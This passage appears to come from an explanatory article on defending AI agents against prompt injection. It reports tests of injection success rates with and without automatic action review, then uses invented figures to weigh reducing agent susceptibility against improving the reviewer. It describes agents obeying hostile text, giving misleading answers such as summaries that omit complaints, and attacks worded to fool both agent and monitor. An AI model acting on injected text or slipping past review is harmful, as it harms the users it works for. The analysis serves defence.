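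Automatic review also helps against injections, but how much depends on the model behind it. Trajectory Labs tested each model on 72 scenarios, running each scenario ten times.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded without review | Attempts that succeeded with review |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex with OpenAI's automatic review, which OpenAI has since updated. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and the attacks were not tailored to any of these models. Taken at face value, the results show that review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol, while almost no attacks on the Claude models succeeded even without review. A company using a model as resistant as the Claude models needs action review mainly to catch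 the model's mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A budget with invented numbers

Suppose a company has money for one improvement. It can make its agents less likely to go along with hostile text, or it can make its action reviewer miss fewer harmful actions. The figures in this example are invented.

Over a year, the agents read 10,000 hostile texts and obey 2% of them, which produces 200 harmful actions. The agents also attempt 100 harmful actions by mistake. The reviewer misses 10% of both kinds, and each missed action costs $1,000. Mistakes cause $10,000 of the $30,000 loss. Halving the reviewer's miss rate saves $15,000, while halving the rate at which agents obey hostile texts saves $10,000, because it doesn't prevent mistakes.

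Now suppose 3% of the hostile texts also lead to a misleading answer, such as the product summary that leaves out complaints, at an average cost of $50 each. The action reviewer does not reduce the number of these answers, but an agent less susceptible to what it reads gives fewer of them.

| Cause of loss | Yearly loss | Saved by halving missed actions | Saved by halving susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
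| Actions that attackers cause | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Mistaken actions | $10,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Misleading answers | $15,000 | $0 | $7,500 |
| Total | $45,000 | $15,000 | $17,500 |

With misleading answers included, reducing susceptibility saves more. In symbols, the yearly loss is

L = N × q × m × c + E × m × c + N × r × d

where N is the number of hostile texts, q the share obeyed, m the share of harmful actions missed, c the cost of each, E the number of mistaken actions, r the share of texts that lead to a misleading answer, and d the cost of each answer. Halving m halves the first two terms. Halving susceptibility, which means halving both q and r, halves the first and third.

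The first term therefore cancels out, so the choice depends on whether mistaken actions cost more than misleading answers. In this example, the two options are equal when a misleading answer costs about $33.

The result also depends on how much hostile text the agents read. With 1,000 hostile texts instead of 10,000, and the same number of mistakes, halving missed actions would save $6,000 and halving susceptibility only $1,750. A coding agent that works mostly on a company's own files may read relatively little hostile text, while an assistant that reads shopping pages all day is more likely to read a lot.

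The most important assumption is that the agent's failures and the reviewer's failures are independent. Halving obedience saves $10,000 on attackers' actions only if the attacks it stops were as likely as the others to get past the reviewer. Suppose training stops the 100 crudest of the 200 attacks that used to work, but the reviewer already caught all of those. The 20 damaging actions would still get through, and the company would save nothing on this part of the budget. An attacker who disguises an action as part of the user's task may also fool both the agent and the reviewer with the same words.

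The example also assumes that one improvement halves both obedience and misleading answers. The experiments with planted falsehoods suggest otherwise. GPT-5.5 resisted injected commands much better than GPT-5.2 did, but it resisted the most persuasive false claim hardly any better. If the company halved obedience but left misleading answers unchanged, it would save $10,000, and improving the reviewer would again be better.

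Halving is assumed to cost the same on each side, which is unlikely. Most companies cannot retrain the model they use, but they can switch to a more resistant one, restrict what it reads, or make review stricter. The prices of these options differ greatly. An average of $1,000 per action also obscures rare disasters, although spending caps can limit some of them.

Finally, the example assumes a better reviewer costs nothing to run, but a stricter one also blocks more legitimate work. Suppose the company's agents take a million harmless actions in the year as well as the 300 harmful ones, and it uses a two-stage reviewer with Anthropic's error rates. Using only the first stage would stop about 31 more harmful actions than using both, saving about $31,000. It would also block 81,000 more harmless actions, so it would be worthwhile only if each false alarm cost less than about 39 cents. A false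 alarm might cost less than that if the agent simply tries another way, but not if it interrupts an engineer.
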